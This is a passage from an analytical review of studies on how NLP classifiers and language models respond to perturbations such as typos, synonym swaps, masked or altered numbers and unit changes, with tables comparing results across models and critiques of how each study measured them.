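The model trained on unedited claims scores best on unedited claims and by far the worst after label-changing edits. It also labelled 96.8% of the unedited false claims correctly, so it can evidently separate true claims from false ones while making almost no use of the number. Aarnes and Setty conclude that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to confirm the wording of a claim instead of checking it. The evidence may also reveal the verdict. The researchers removed the verdict summaries, but an article that debunks a claim may still read differently from one that confirms it,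 and this cue would remain after any edit to the claim. The label-changing examples would make such a cue useless during training, because they pair the same evidence with both a true and a false claim.

### Why the label-preserving results matter

The hypothetical model in the last row gets every label-changing edit right without using its input, just as a classifier that always answers *routine* passes every invariance test. It would also get 70% of the unedited test claims right, because 615 of the 879 are false. It fails only on the true claims, so a report should include the label-preserving results too.

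Real models can also favor answering "false". GPT-5.4 Pro answered "false" to 21.9% of the true claims before any edit, so the changed number does not explain all of its 86.1% on changed values. A fairer measure is how much more often a model answers "false" when the value changes than when it stays the same. The edits that write a number in another form suit this comparison because both versions come from the same 216 true claims.

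| Model | "False", same value | "False", changed value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.6% | 86.1% | 67.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 12.6% | 69.6% | 57.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited claims | 4.2% | 7.4% | 3.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on all six types | 8.8% | 96.3% | 87.5 points |
| Always "false" | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

By this measure, GPT-5.4 Pro responds strongly to the value, and training on edited claims gives Qwen3-8B a real improvement. When trained on unedited claims, Qwen3-8B does little better than a model that always gives the same answer.

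The same check helps with prompts. *NumPert* added a worked example of each kind of false claim to the prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in reasoning mode, accuracy on claims with a minus sign rose from 58.8% to 88.2%. Accuracy on unedited true claims fell from 71.5% to 63.1%, so part of the gain came from the model answering "false" more often.

### Is a claim with a hidden number false?

GPT-5.4 Pro scored its lowest on masked claims. It labeled 17.0% of them false, compared with 21.9% of the unedited true claims, so hiding the number did not make it more likely to label a claim false.

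Whether this is an error depends on how one reads the claim. If the evidence puts unemployment at 3.5% and the claim says that it fell to "####", the evidence does not contradict the claim, because the claim no longer gives a figure. One could call the claim unverifiable, or read it as saying that unemployment fell to some level, which is true. Aarnes and Setty call it false because the value is missing. With only two labels available, this amounts to a rule that incomplete claims count as false, and the prompt for the main experiment does not state that rule.

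The error analysis in *NumPert* supports this reading. Models often treated the masked number as a placeholder and filled it in from the evidence. This broke the intended rule, but many people would do the same with a smudged figure in a document. The models also treated many minus signs as typing errors, which is sensible for a quantity that cannot be negative, such as an unemployment rate. Ideally, a fact-checker should flag both problems, and a third label such as "cannot verify" would let it do so.

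Every masked claim in the training data is labelled "false", so a model can learn that "#" means "false" without comparing anything. It can learn the same shortcut from the minus sign. The test itself introduces both cues, which makes the 100% score for masking hard to interpret. A better test would include some true claims with genuine negative numbers, and some where the masked figure doesn't affect the verdict.

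Masking and minus signs also affect how the models compare. Aarnes and Setty report that even a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on all six types, beats GPT-5.4 Pro on label-changing edits by 88.4% to 74.0%. Without those two types, GPT-5.4 Pro gets roughly 90% of the remaining claims right and the small model 84%. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B still leads with 97%.

### What one kind of edit teaches about another

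Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B on one type of perturbation at a time, along with unedited claims, to test whether this taught the model to compare quantities. If it did, training on one type should also help with the others. The last two columns give the model's average accuracy on claims that were originally true, over all the types that apply.

| Type used in training | Same type, label-changing | All label-changing | All label-preserving |
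|---|---|---|---|
| "About" | 96.4% | 60.5% | 89.7% |
| New form | 97.2% | 76.0% | 67.9% |
| Range | 97.4% | 55.1% | 94.9% |
| Minus sign | 98.1% | 41.8% | 87.7% |
| Masking | 100.0% | 42.5% | 93.2% |
| Random number | 97.7% | 80.6% | 58.9% |
| All six | – | 97.7% | 91.4% |

Each model did well on the type of edit it was trained on and badly on at least one other. Training on random numbers transferred best to the other label-changing edits, but the resulting model accepted only 18.4% of true claims that gave a correct range. It still accepted 94.9% of true claims with the right number in another form, so it had apparently learned to require the exact value. That would be a poor rule for a fact-checker, since people often round numbers when they speak.

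Aarnes and Setty also left out one type of training example at a time. Without masked examples, accuracy on masked claims was 13.4%. Without examples in a new form, accuracy on changed values of that kind was 62.0%, below the 69.6% of the model with no fine-tuning. Leaving out random numbers or "about" barely affected the label-changing results, and they call these two types redundant. But the model trained without "about" accepted just 54.0% of true claims after the word was added, so that type was redundant only for the label-changing results.

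A model trained only on edited claims scored 98.7% on the label-changing edits and 94.5% on the label-preserving ones, better than the model trained on both edited and unedited claims. Its training data still included true claims, which came from the label-preserving edits.

The researchers grouped the perturbed claims by how far the number had moved, to check whether the fine-tuned model compares quantities or only detects signs of editing. Training on all six types raised accuracy by 7.5 points for changes of up to 10% (from 88.0% to 95.5%), but by only 2.9 points for changes of more than 100% (from 96.7% to 99.6%). The researchers argue that a model that only detected edits would gain most where the edit is most obvious, so this pattern suggests that the model compares quantities.

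The argument is weaker than it looks, because the untrained model made few errors on large changes. Training removed about 62% of the errors on changes of up to 10%, but between 80% and 90% of the errors in each group of larger changes, so by this measure the model improved least on the least obvious edits. The results still show that it handles small differences well, but they can't rule out that it also uses signs of editing.

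Some of the learning carried over to Spanish claims, which the model had not trained on. The model trained on all six types labelled 97.1% of the label-changing Spanish examples correctly. The untrained model scored 73.7%, but the two figures are hard to compare because it gave a usable answer for only a quarter of those examples.

### When the evidence changes instead

A model that compares a claim with its evidence should notice a mismatch whichever one changed. VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, can be used to test this because it pairs a claim with the versions of a sentence before and after an edit. Aarnes and Setty selected revisions that changed a number, which gave them 5,227 pairs where one version supports the claim and the other refutes it.

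A pair counted as correct only if the model labelled both versions correctly. A model that always outputs "false" therefore scores zero, because it mislabels one version in every pair.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | VitaminC, single examples | VitaminC, pairs | QuanTemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 84.3% | – |
| Edited QuanTemp claims | 78.4% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC revisions | 98.1% | 96.6% | 80.9% |
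| Both | 98.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Training on edited claims made the model much worse at handling changed evidence. It wrongly confirmed the claim in 31.5% of pairs, up from 8.4% before training. In a typical error, the model confirmed that a film "grossed more than $25 million" when the figure in the evidence was $24.9 million. It seems to have checked whether the two numbers were close and ignored "more than".

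Aarnes and Setty conclude that robustness to changed claims and robustness to changed evidence are distinct abilities. One of their label-changing examples suggests another explanation, that the difficulty lies in claims that state a limit, such as "over" or "more than", whether the edit is in the claim or the evidence. They change "over 30 million filed" to "over 10–15 million filed" and label the result false. But if 30 million people filed, then more than 15 million did, so the new claim is literally true. Training on many such examples would teach a model to ignore "over" and "more than". Editing limits in both claims and evidence would help separate the two explanations.

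A prompt that explained how to treat such limits raised the score on pairs from 54.5% to 69.2%, still well below the untrained model. The comparison is also uneven. The untrained model writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it answers, while the fine-tuned one answers immediately. The VitaminC evidence is a single sentence with a median of 26 words, whereas the QuanTemp evidence has a median of 535. The researchers say that this shift puts the fine-tuned model at a disadvantage. That would exaggerate its deficit, though they call the deficit a conservative estimate.

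Training one model on both datasets removed the problem, and this model slightly outperformed each specialised model on that model's own test. A classifier that must handle changes on both sides therefore needs training examples of both.

### Numbers in similarity scores

Many attacks use a similarity score to check that an edit has kept the meaning. Such a score would be a poor judge of numeric edits if it hardly reacted to the value. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, examined BERTScore, which compares two sentences token by token. For each token in one sentence, it finds the token in the other whose vector is most similar, and then it averages these similarities:

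score = (1 ÷ m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)

Here m is the number of tokens in the first sentence, and hᵢ and h′ⱼ are the token vectors of the two sentences. The full measure calculates this in both directions and combines the results. It gave 0.97 to a sentence reporting a 2% revenue increase paired with one reporting a 20% increase.

In another example, "Revenue increased by 3.56%" scored 0.9639 against the same sentence with 4%, but the sentence with 4% scored 0.9764 against the one with 40%. A tenfold difference thus lowered the score less than a difference of 0.44 percentage points. The researchers think that 4 matches 40 because they share a digit. A likelier reason is that 4 and 40 are single tokens in identical surroundings, whereas 3.56 splits into "3", "." and "56", which leaves extra tokens without a good match.

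To test this on a larger scale, they changed figures in company filings, financial news and social media posts. BERTScore ranked the closest version above the most distant one 92.1% of the time for random changes and 83.1% for rule-based changes, such as adding a decimal or shifting a date. When they compared changes in two different sentences, BERTScore picked the pair with the smaller numerical difference only 67.3% of the time for random changes and 48.2% for rule-based ones, which is about chance. A version of BERT trained further on financial text did no better.

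The last result probably overstates the fault, because the test ranks changes by absolute difference. It ranks a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 above one from 10 to 20, although most readers would consider the second more drastic. The ranking also ignores units such as million and billion, so "15M" counts as 15. One of the rules rewrites 110 million as 0.11 billion, which is the same amount, but the ranking puts the two 109.89 apart, so the test would penalise a score that correctly treated them as equal.

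Vectors for whole sentences have a similar weakness. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the right answer's vector was closer to the question's 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. One model built for finance was right 67.9% of the time when figures were written like 8%, but 58.4% when they were written like 0.08.

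This is only indirect evidence about classifiers. Two sentences about the same investor should have similar vectors, and a classifier trained on those vectors might still learn to pick out the part that encodes the number. It would need to do this to distinguish clinical notes that record blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110, an example Deng and colleagues mention. A high similarity score does not guarantee that a numeric edit preserves the label. It is safer to calculate the old and new quantities and compare them with the threshold that determines the label.

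### Changing only the unit

None of these experiments changes only the unit in clinical, financial or requirements text and then checks a classifier's label. Aarnes and Setty state that their results do not guarantee robustness to unit conversions. *FinNuE* changes weeks to days and millions to billions, but its published results combine these edits with others and concern a similarity score. It is therefore uncertain whether a classifier that detects a changed number, such as 50 mg, would also detect a changed unit, such as 5 g.

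A tester can find out with four versions of the warfarin note. The last two columns show what two faulty classifiers would output. One uses only the number and treats anything above 10 as urgent. The other uses only the unit and treats grams as urgent.

| Dose | Correct label | Number only | Unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | Routine | Routine | Routine |
| 50 mg | Urgent | Urgent | Routine |
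| 5 g | Urgent | Routine | Urgent |
| 0.005 g | Routine | Routine | Urgent |

Each faulty classifier labels at least two of the four versions correctly, so testing one edited dose may not reveal the fault. Testing all four exposes both faulty classifiers, because only a classifier that combines the number with the unit can label every version correctly.

A classifier that fails on "0.005 g" of warfarin may be reacting to an unfamiliar expression, as it might to a rare synonym, because doctors do not normally prescribe warfarin in grams. A drug whose dose appears in both units would make a better test. Metformin, a diabetes drug, comes in 500 mg and 1 g tablets, so "500 mg" and "0.5 g" are both plausible in a note.

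The right answer again depends on the task. If a software specification says that a page shall load within 200 milliseconds, changing this to 200 seconds makes the requirement absurd, but a classifier that separates requirements from background text should still label the sentence a requirement. Similarly, changing a loss of 110 million dollars to 110 billion should leave a sentiment label negative, because both are clearly bad news. But a classifier that flags losses above a billion dollars should change its answer, even though only one letter of the text has changed.

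## How results differ across the families

The results for typos, synonym swaps, masking and corrupted numbers can't be ranked against each other because they come from different models, datasets and perturbation rates. To find out which family does the most harm, a tester has to apply several to the same model. Few experiments do this, and those that do tend to leave out masking, numbers or both.

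### An early comparison on question classification

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested four models on five language tasks. One task, TREC, is ordinary classification of short questions into 50 types, such as distance or definition. The researchers fine-tuned a large version of BERT on clean questions, then randomly edited the test questions. The table gives the model's scores with at most one edit per question.

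| Perturbation | BERT's score | Questions behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | Full test set |
| Letter inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped | 76.1 to 77.4 | Unchecked output of the software |
| Letter repeated | 78.8 | Unchecked |
| Case change | 78.3 | Unchecked |
| Common misspelling | 58.4 | Unchecked; the edit needs a word from a fixed list |
| Word repeated | 89.3 | Unchecked |
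| Verb tense changed | 89.0 | Unchecked |
| Singular and plural verbs exchanged | 88.2 | Unchecked |
| Words reordered | 74.5 | Unchecked |
| Word deleted | 75.1 | 200 checked by hand |
| Synonym swap | 65.7 | 200 checked by hand |
| Negation added or removed | 89.1 | 200 checked by hand |

The last column matters because the scores come from different sets of questions. For synonyms, deletions and negation, annotators corrected or discarded faulty questions until they had 200 for each kind of edit, as in Moradi and colleagues' study of clinical text. For synonyms, they had to check 239 questions to get 200. The published tables don't include a clean score for those 200, so part of the 24.7-point fall for synonyms may be because the selected questions were harder. With only 200 questions, a score of 65.7 also has a margin of error of almost 7 points either way, though a fall this large is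 still very unlikely to be due to chance.

The score for common misspellings is harder to interpret. The edit works only if the question contains a word from a Wikipedia list of common errors. If the score covers only such questions, they may differ from the rest of the test set. If it also covers unedited questions, the misspellings did more damage to the edited ones than the score suggests. BERT scored almost 20 points lower on common misspellings than on random typos, although one would expect it to cope better with familiar errors. A possible reason is that random typos often fall on unimportant words, while the list favours hard-to-spell words, such as "fluorescent", which may carry more of the question's meaning.

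Moradi and Samwald conclude that the models were generally more sensitive to character-level edits than to word-level ones. BERT's score on TREC fell by an average of 15.8 points with character-level edits and 8.8 points with word-level ones. But the word-level average includes very different results, such as a fall of 24.7 points for synonyms and 1.1 points for repeated words. If the researchers had tested only deletions, synonyms and reordered words, the word-level average would have been 18.6 points, higher than the character-level average.

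Which model was most robust also depended on the edit. ELMo, an older network that builds its word vectors from characters, scored only 84.8 on clean questions, but it beat BERT by 80.4 to 77.4 when a question had an inserted letter. When the words were reordered, ELMo scored 62.9, far below BERT's 74.5 and XLNet's 83.1. Moradi and Samwald suggest that XLNet did well because its original training had it predict words in many different orders.

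### Training on one kind of edit and testing on the others

In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) examined how training a model against one kind of perturbation affects its response to others. Their task is natural language inference, a classification task with three labels, but the premise is a table of facts instead of running text.

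The researchers edited only the sentence, not the table. Typos and paraphrases should leave the correct label unchanged, but changing a number or place, or adding a negation, often changes it. In one example, the table gives May 2018 as the start of a comic series. The researchers labelled the sentence "'Case Closed' has run over 5 years" as following from the table, but the version with 10 years contradicts it.

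They took a large RoBERTa model that had already learned the task, trained it further on 500 edited examples of one kind, and tested it on 1,000 examples of every kind. The last row shows a model trained on 500 examples of each kind together. All figures are percentage accuracies.

| Further training | Clean | Typos | Paraphrases | Negation | Numbers | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 57.3 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 |
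| Typos | 75.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Paraphrases | 73.6 | 58.3 | 66.8 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 62.4 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 47.3 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 |
| Places | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| All five | 72.6 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 |

Training on examples with edited numbers raised accuracy on numeric edits by 18.2 points. It also raised accuracy on edits to places by 12.8 points, although the training examples contained no such edits. However, it lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on typos and 10.7 points on clean sentences. Training on examples with edited places had much the same effect.

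A likely explanation is that both kinds of edit turn many true sentences into contradictions, so a model trained on 500 of the edited sentences may just learn to answer "contradicts" more often. That would help on both of these test sets and hurt on clean or misspelt sentences. Counting how often each RoBERTa model predicts each label would test this explanation. Aarnes and Setty's numeric claims raise a similar problem, since a model that always answers "false" gets every label-changing edit right.

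Training on typos or paraphrases did little to improve accuracy on them. Accuracy on typos rose by 1.9 points after training on typos, and accuracy on paraphrases fell slightly after training on paraphrases. The score on clean text rose in both cases.

Training on all five kinds of edit together did best overall. It raised accuracy on the edited sets by an average of 8.5 points and left the clean score almost unchanged. The whole gain came from negation (19.2 points), numbers (14.8) and places (10.3), while accuracy fell by 0.3 points on typos and 1.5 on paraphrases. It also fell from 62.3% to 59.2% on another test set, with tables from unfamiliar subjects. The mixed model was trained on 2,500 extra examples and the other models on 500, so the comparison is not quite even.

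Training on the five kinds of edits one after another worked less well, because the model partly forgot the earlier ones. When numbers came first and typos last, accuracy on numeric edits was 56.1%, below the 67.2% of the model with no further training. When typos came first and numbers last, accuracy on numeric edits was 85.4%, but accuracy on typos was 48.8%.

Gupta and colleagues also tested prompted language models. For these, they reported accuracy on the same sentences before and after the edit, so the columns are easier to compare than those for RoBERTa. The table shows the fall in accuracy in percentage points, based on 300 sentences of each kind and a prompt without worked examples.

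| Model | Typos | Paraphrases | Negation | Numbers | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.0 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.0 | 5.7 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 7.6 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

Typos did the most harm to GPT-3.5 and the least to Llama 2, and corrupted numbers had the opposite order. With samples of this size, gaps of a few points mean little, and the order for Flan-T5 could easily change in another sample. The contrast between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 is much larger. All three models are old, but the result is a clear reason not to assume that one family is hardest for every model.

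Adding examples to the prompt had a different effect from training. When GPT-3.5's prompt explained typos and included worked examples of them, its accuracy rose on all five kinds of edit, including from 51.0% to 67.6% on typos and from 62.7% to 66.0% on numbers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that explaining one kind of perturbation prepares the model for others. But part of the gain came from having any worked examples in the prompt. With only clean examples, GPT-3.5 reached 63.0% on typos, and it scored 69.6% on negation, compared with 65.3% when the examples contained typos.

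### Perturbations that are easy to detect

None of these results explains why one perturbation does more harm than another. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, proposed that a perturbation is more harmful if a model can easily learn to detect it. They call this property learnability and measure it as follows:

1. Toss a coin for every training text and label it 0 or 1, regardless of what it says.
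2. Apply the perturbation to a share p of the texts labelled 1, and leave all other texts alone.
3. Train a model on these labels. Only the perturbation goes with the label, so the model can do better than chance only by detecting it.
4. Take the test texts labelled 1. Measure the model's accuracy when all of them are perturbed, and again when none of them is. The difference is the learnability at p.

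Suppose 1,000 training texts have the label 1 and p is 0.02, so 20 of them contain the perturbation. If the trained model gives the label 1 to 85% of the test texts when they are perturbed and to 48% of the same texts when they are clean, the learnability is 0.85 − 0.48 = 0.37. When p is 1, every perturbation is easy to detect, and the learnability is close to its maximum of 1. The differences between perturbations are most informative when the model has few examples to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues tried eight values of p, from 0.001 to 1, and gave more weight to the results for small values.

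In a separate experiment, they trained the same kinds of model on clean texts with the real labels and measured how much accuracy changed on perturbed test texts. They used BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and an older recurrent network, with eight perturbations that included keyboard typos, random capitals, shuffled words, and digits in place of letters ("qui3t"). The rank correlation between learnability and the change in accuracy was −0.64 for IMDB reviews, −0.82 for Yelp reviews and −0.70 for pairs of Quora questions. The perturbations that a model learned to detect most easily usually lowered its accuracy most, even though the models in this second experiment had not trained on them.

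Adding perturbed texts to the training data also helped most with the perturbations that were easiest to detect, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. This is partly expected, since a larger drop in performance leaves more room for improvement, but Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the result.

They acknowledge that they have not shown that learnability causes the harm. The severity of the edits could produce the same correlation. Replacing letters with digits changes most of the words in their example sentence, while the keyboard typo changes one, and a heavier edit is easier to detect and more damaging. Varying the number of edits within one kind of perturbation would help separate the effects of learnability and severity.

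The eight perturbations are mostly structural noise and include no synonym swaps, masking or numeric corruption. The relation seems unlikely to extend to numbers. Changing 5 mg to 50 mg leaves an ordinary sentence with no sign of corruption, so low learnability would predict that the classifier keeps its label. Keeping the label would pass an invariance test, but it is an error here because the dose has changed.

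### Edits that two models both ignore

Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, compared models by finding edits that barely affect one model's output and checking whether they also barely affect a second model's. The edits were either synonyms from WordNet or typos that swap letters inside a word. The search looked for the edit that changed the first model's probabilities as little as possible, whereas most searches look for one that changes the prediction.

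The main measure is the share of edits leaving the first model's label unchanged that also leave the second model's label unchanged. The two models don't have to agree on the label. Suppose one model labels a comment about a video game inoffensive and another, built for a children's site, labels it offensive. If both keep their labels when "killer" becomes "slayer", they share that invariance.

Rawal and Toneva compared BERT with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it, on film-review sentiment. The two had similar accuracies, 93% and 89.5%. Among changes that didn't affect BERT, synonym swaps were much more likely than typos to leave DistilBERT unaffected too. They suggest this is because both models trained by filling in missing words in the same texts, which taught them similar things about interchangeable words but contained few misspellings.

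The difference may also reflect how well the search worked. Even the mildest typos it found moved BERT's probabilities more than the mildest synonyms did, and a few changed BERT's label. Rawal and Toneva excluded those cases, but the remaining typos may still have been harsher than the synonyms.

In a comparison of five sizes of BERT, larger models shared more invariances with models of every size. Synonym swaps that had little effect on small models also tended to have little effect on larger ones, but swaps that had little effect on the largest model often affected small models.

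Like an invariance test, the measure can give a perfect score to a model that assigns every text the same label. The study included a BERT network with no pretraining, on which the researchers had trained only a final layer. It labelled every review positive, so its label never changed after a swap and it got a perfect score. It scored much lower on a second measure, which also compares how far the two models' probabilities move. Scores on this second measure rose gradually during pretraining.

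### Language models on exam questions

The largest recent comparisons use question-answering benchmarks, which are not ordinary classification. In a multiple-choice exam, "B" means something different in every question, so there is no fixed set of labels to learn. The results show how perturbations affect large language models in general and may not carry over to a prompted classifier.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied four groups of perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level edits include typos, split words and extra spaces. Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrasing rewords the question. The table shows how many percentage points scores fell under the most harmful perturbation in each group, averaged over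 the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Padding, which only adds characters around the question, caused by far the largest drop for Llama 3.1 8B but the smallest for GPT-5. The table reports the worst perturbation in each group, so groups with more variants have more chances to produce a bad result.

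Romanou and colleagues also ranked six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after a perturbation. A single perturbation changed the order in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change, including two closely matched models trading places, which can easily happen by chance. The rank correlations show how large the changes were. With six models, the correlation between two rankings is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ 210

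where d is the number of places that each model moves. If two neighbours trade places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.94. If one model drops three places and three others each move up one, Σd² is 12 and ρ is 0.66. In tests without worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, which corresponds to about two such trades. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67, which is enough to change which model a developer would choose.

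Romanou and colleagues divided the variance of the results into a part that comes from differences in wording and a part that comes from some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model answers two questions in four versions each. It gets the first question right every time and the second in two of the four versions. Overall it is right 75% of the time, and the variance of its answers, scored as right or wrong, is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance between versions of the same question is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. Two thirds of the variance therefore comes from the wording, and the rest comes from the difference in difficulty.

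By this measure, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because the researchers ran each version once, and some models may answer identical prompts differently.

Perturbations can also reinforce each other. When Romanou and colleagues applied two in a row to questions for Qwen3-8B, some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single perturbation did. The result depended on which perturbation was applied first. Separate tests of each family can therefore miss failures on texts with more than one kind of change.

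#### Changing the words or changing the sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, found that synonym swaps lower accuracy, whereas Brittlebench suggests that rewording is mostly harmless. They tested 23 language models on two altered versions of the MMLU questions, both written by Llama 3.3 70B. One version replaced words with synonyms. The other kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Average accuracy fell by 7.72 points with synonyms and 1.64 points with changed sentence structure. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on surface-level word patterns than on abstract knowledge of language.

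The paper's own example suggests that part of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that the rewriting model did not always preserve technical terms as instructed. The question is about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and the correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The lexical version changed this to "Ladder of necessities", and changed the wrong option "Expectancy-value", also the name of a theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". The syntactic version left all the options alone. Even a student who knew the subject might hesitate over the lexical version.

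The results on SQuAD, where the model copies its answer from a passage, support this explanation. In that test, the researchers protected the answer from rewording. Averaged over the 23 models, the share of exactly correct answers fell by about 4.2 points for the lexical version and 2.7 for the syntactic one, and the gap between these drops was much smaller than on MMLU. Brittlebench's paraphrases, which reworded the questions, lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by less than a point on average, while the lexical version of MMLU lowered the same model's score by 9.3 points. Repeating the MMLU test with synonyms in the questions only would show how much of the drop comes from rewording the answer options.

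The smallest models appeared the most robust on MMLU. Llama 3.2 1B lost only 0.9 points, but its clean accuracy was 25.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. Accuracy that starts near chance has little room to fall, so a small drop should be read alongside the clean score.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* also found synonym swaps more harmful than typos in its test of marking, though some of its swaps were faulty too. Marking also differs from ordinary classification because the right mark depends on a rubric as well as the text.

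### Why family rankings are fragile

Which family of edits does more harm can depend on how many edits are allowed. With one edit per question, ELMo lost an average of 8.8 points on TREC to character-level edits and 7.3 to word-level ones. With up to four edits, it lost 11.8 and 13.2. There is no neutral way to match severity across families. Allowing one edit per text treats a swapped letter like a replaced word, while allowing an equal number of changed characters would permit ten single-letter typos for each replaced ten-letter word. Matching edits by how often they mislead human readers would be fairer, but it requires many more human judgements.

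Comparisons between studies also confound the family of edit with the method of choosing it. Much of the evidence on synonyms comes from searches for the most damaging swap, while many typo tests place the errors at random. The method alone can make a very large difference, as it did in Jin and colleagues' attack on film reviews. Synonyms chosen by such a search would therefore seem more harmful than random typos even if both families were equally harmful under the same method.

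Another difficulty is that some kinds of edit leave the original label correct more often than others. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 participants to judge texts with up to three edits. For character-level edits, repeated words and changed verb forms, the participants found 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. For deletions, synonyms, negations and reordered words, they judged that 39% still fitted the original label, 12% needed a new label and 49% no longer made sense.

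These judgements cast some doubt on the hand-checked scores for TREC. The annotators had rejected only 39 of 239 questions with synonyms, or 16%, so the participants may have been stricter. The participants also judged texts with more edits and from other datasets, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers put reordered words in the risky group for this study but had not checked them in the main experiment. Some of BERT's errors on questions like "What is the common most color eye?" may therefore be due to flaws in the test. In *Brittlebench*, 99.8% of the judged examples kept everything needed to answer the question, so lost information is less of a problem when comparing its groups.

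The most serious obstacle to comparing results across the families is that they call for opposite behaviour. A classifier that rarely changes its answer does well on typos and badly on changed doses. For example, after Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B on unedited claims, it nearly always accepted a claim that had been true before the edit, whether the edit wrote the same number differently or changed its value. Its accuracy averaged about 52% over the two kinds of edit, which would wrongly suggest that it was guessing.

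The same edit can change the correct answer in one task but not in another. Adding "not" to "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?" doesn't change the type of question, and BERT scored 89.1 on TREC questions with such edits, close to its clean score. In another of Moradi and Samwald's tasks, the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, which a negation can change completely. BERT's score on that task fell from 82.5 to 68.5, the lowest for any of the fourteen perturbations. The relevance of topic terms also varies. In Ming and colleagues' experiment, the word for an animal was irrelevant to most study designs but part of the definition of a veterinary trial.

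### Two models with the same average

An average over families can hide differences between them. In a constructed example, two classifiers sort clinical notes into *routine* and *urgent*. A tester edits the notes in three ways and measures accuracy against the correct label after each edit.

| | Typos | Synonym swaps | Changed doses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 90% | 56% | 80% |
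| Model B | 72% | 80% | 88% | 80% |

Model A handles misspellings well but misses many dangerous doses. Model B usually reacts to the dose but often gives the wrong label when a word is misspelt. A hospital that receives hurriedly typed notes might prefer Model A if a pharmacist checks every dose separately, and Model B if nobody does.

The average also depends on how many kinds of edit the tester includes from each family. If the tester adds two more kinds of typo, and each model scores the same on them as on the first, the average over the five tests is 85.6% for Model A and 76.8% for Model B. If the tester instead adds two more kinds of numeric edit, and each model scores the same on them as on changed doses, the average is 70.4% for Model A and 83.2% for Model B.
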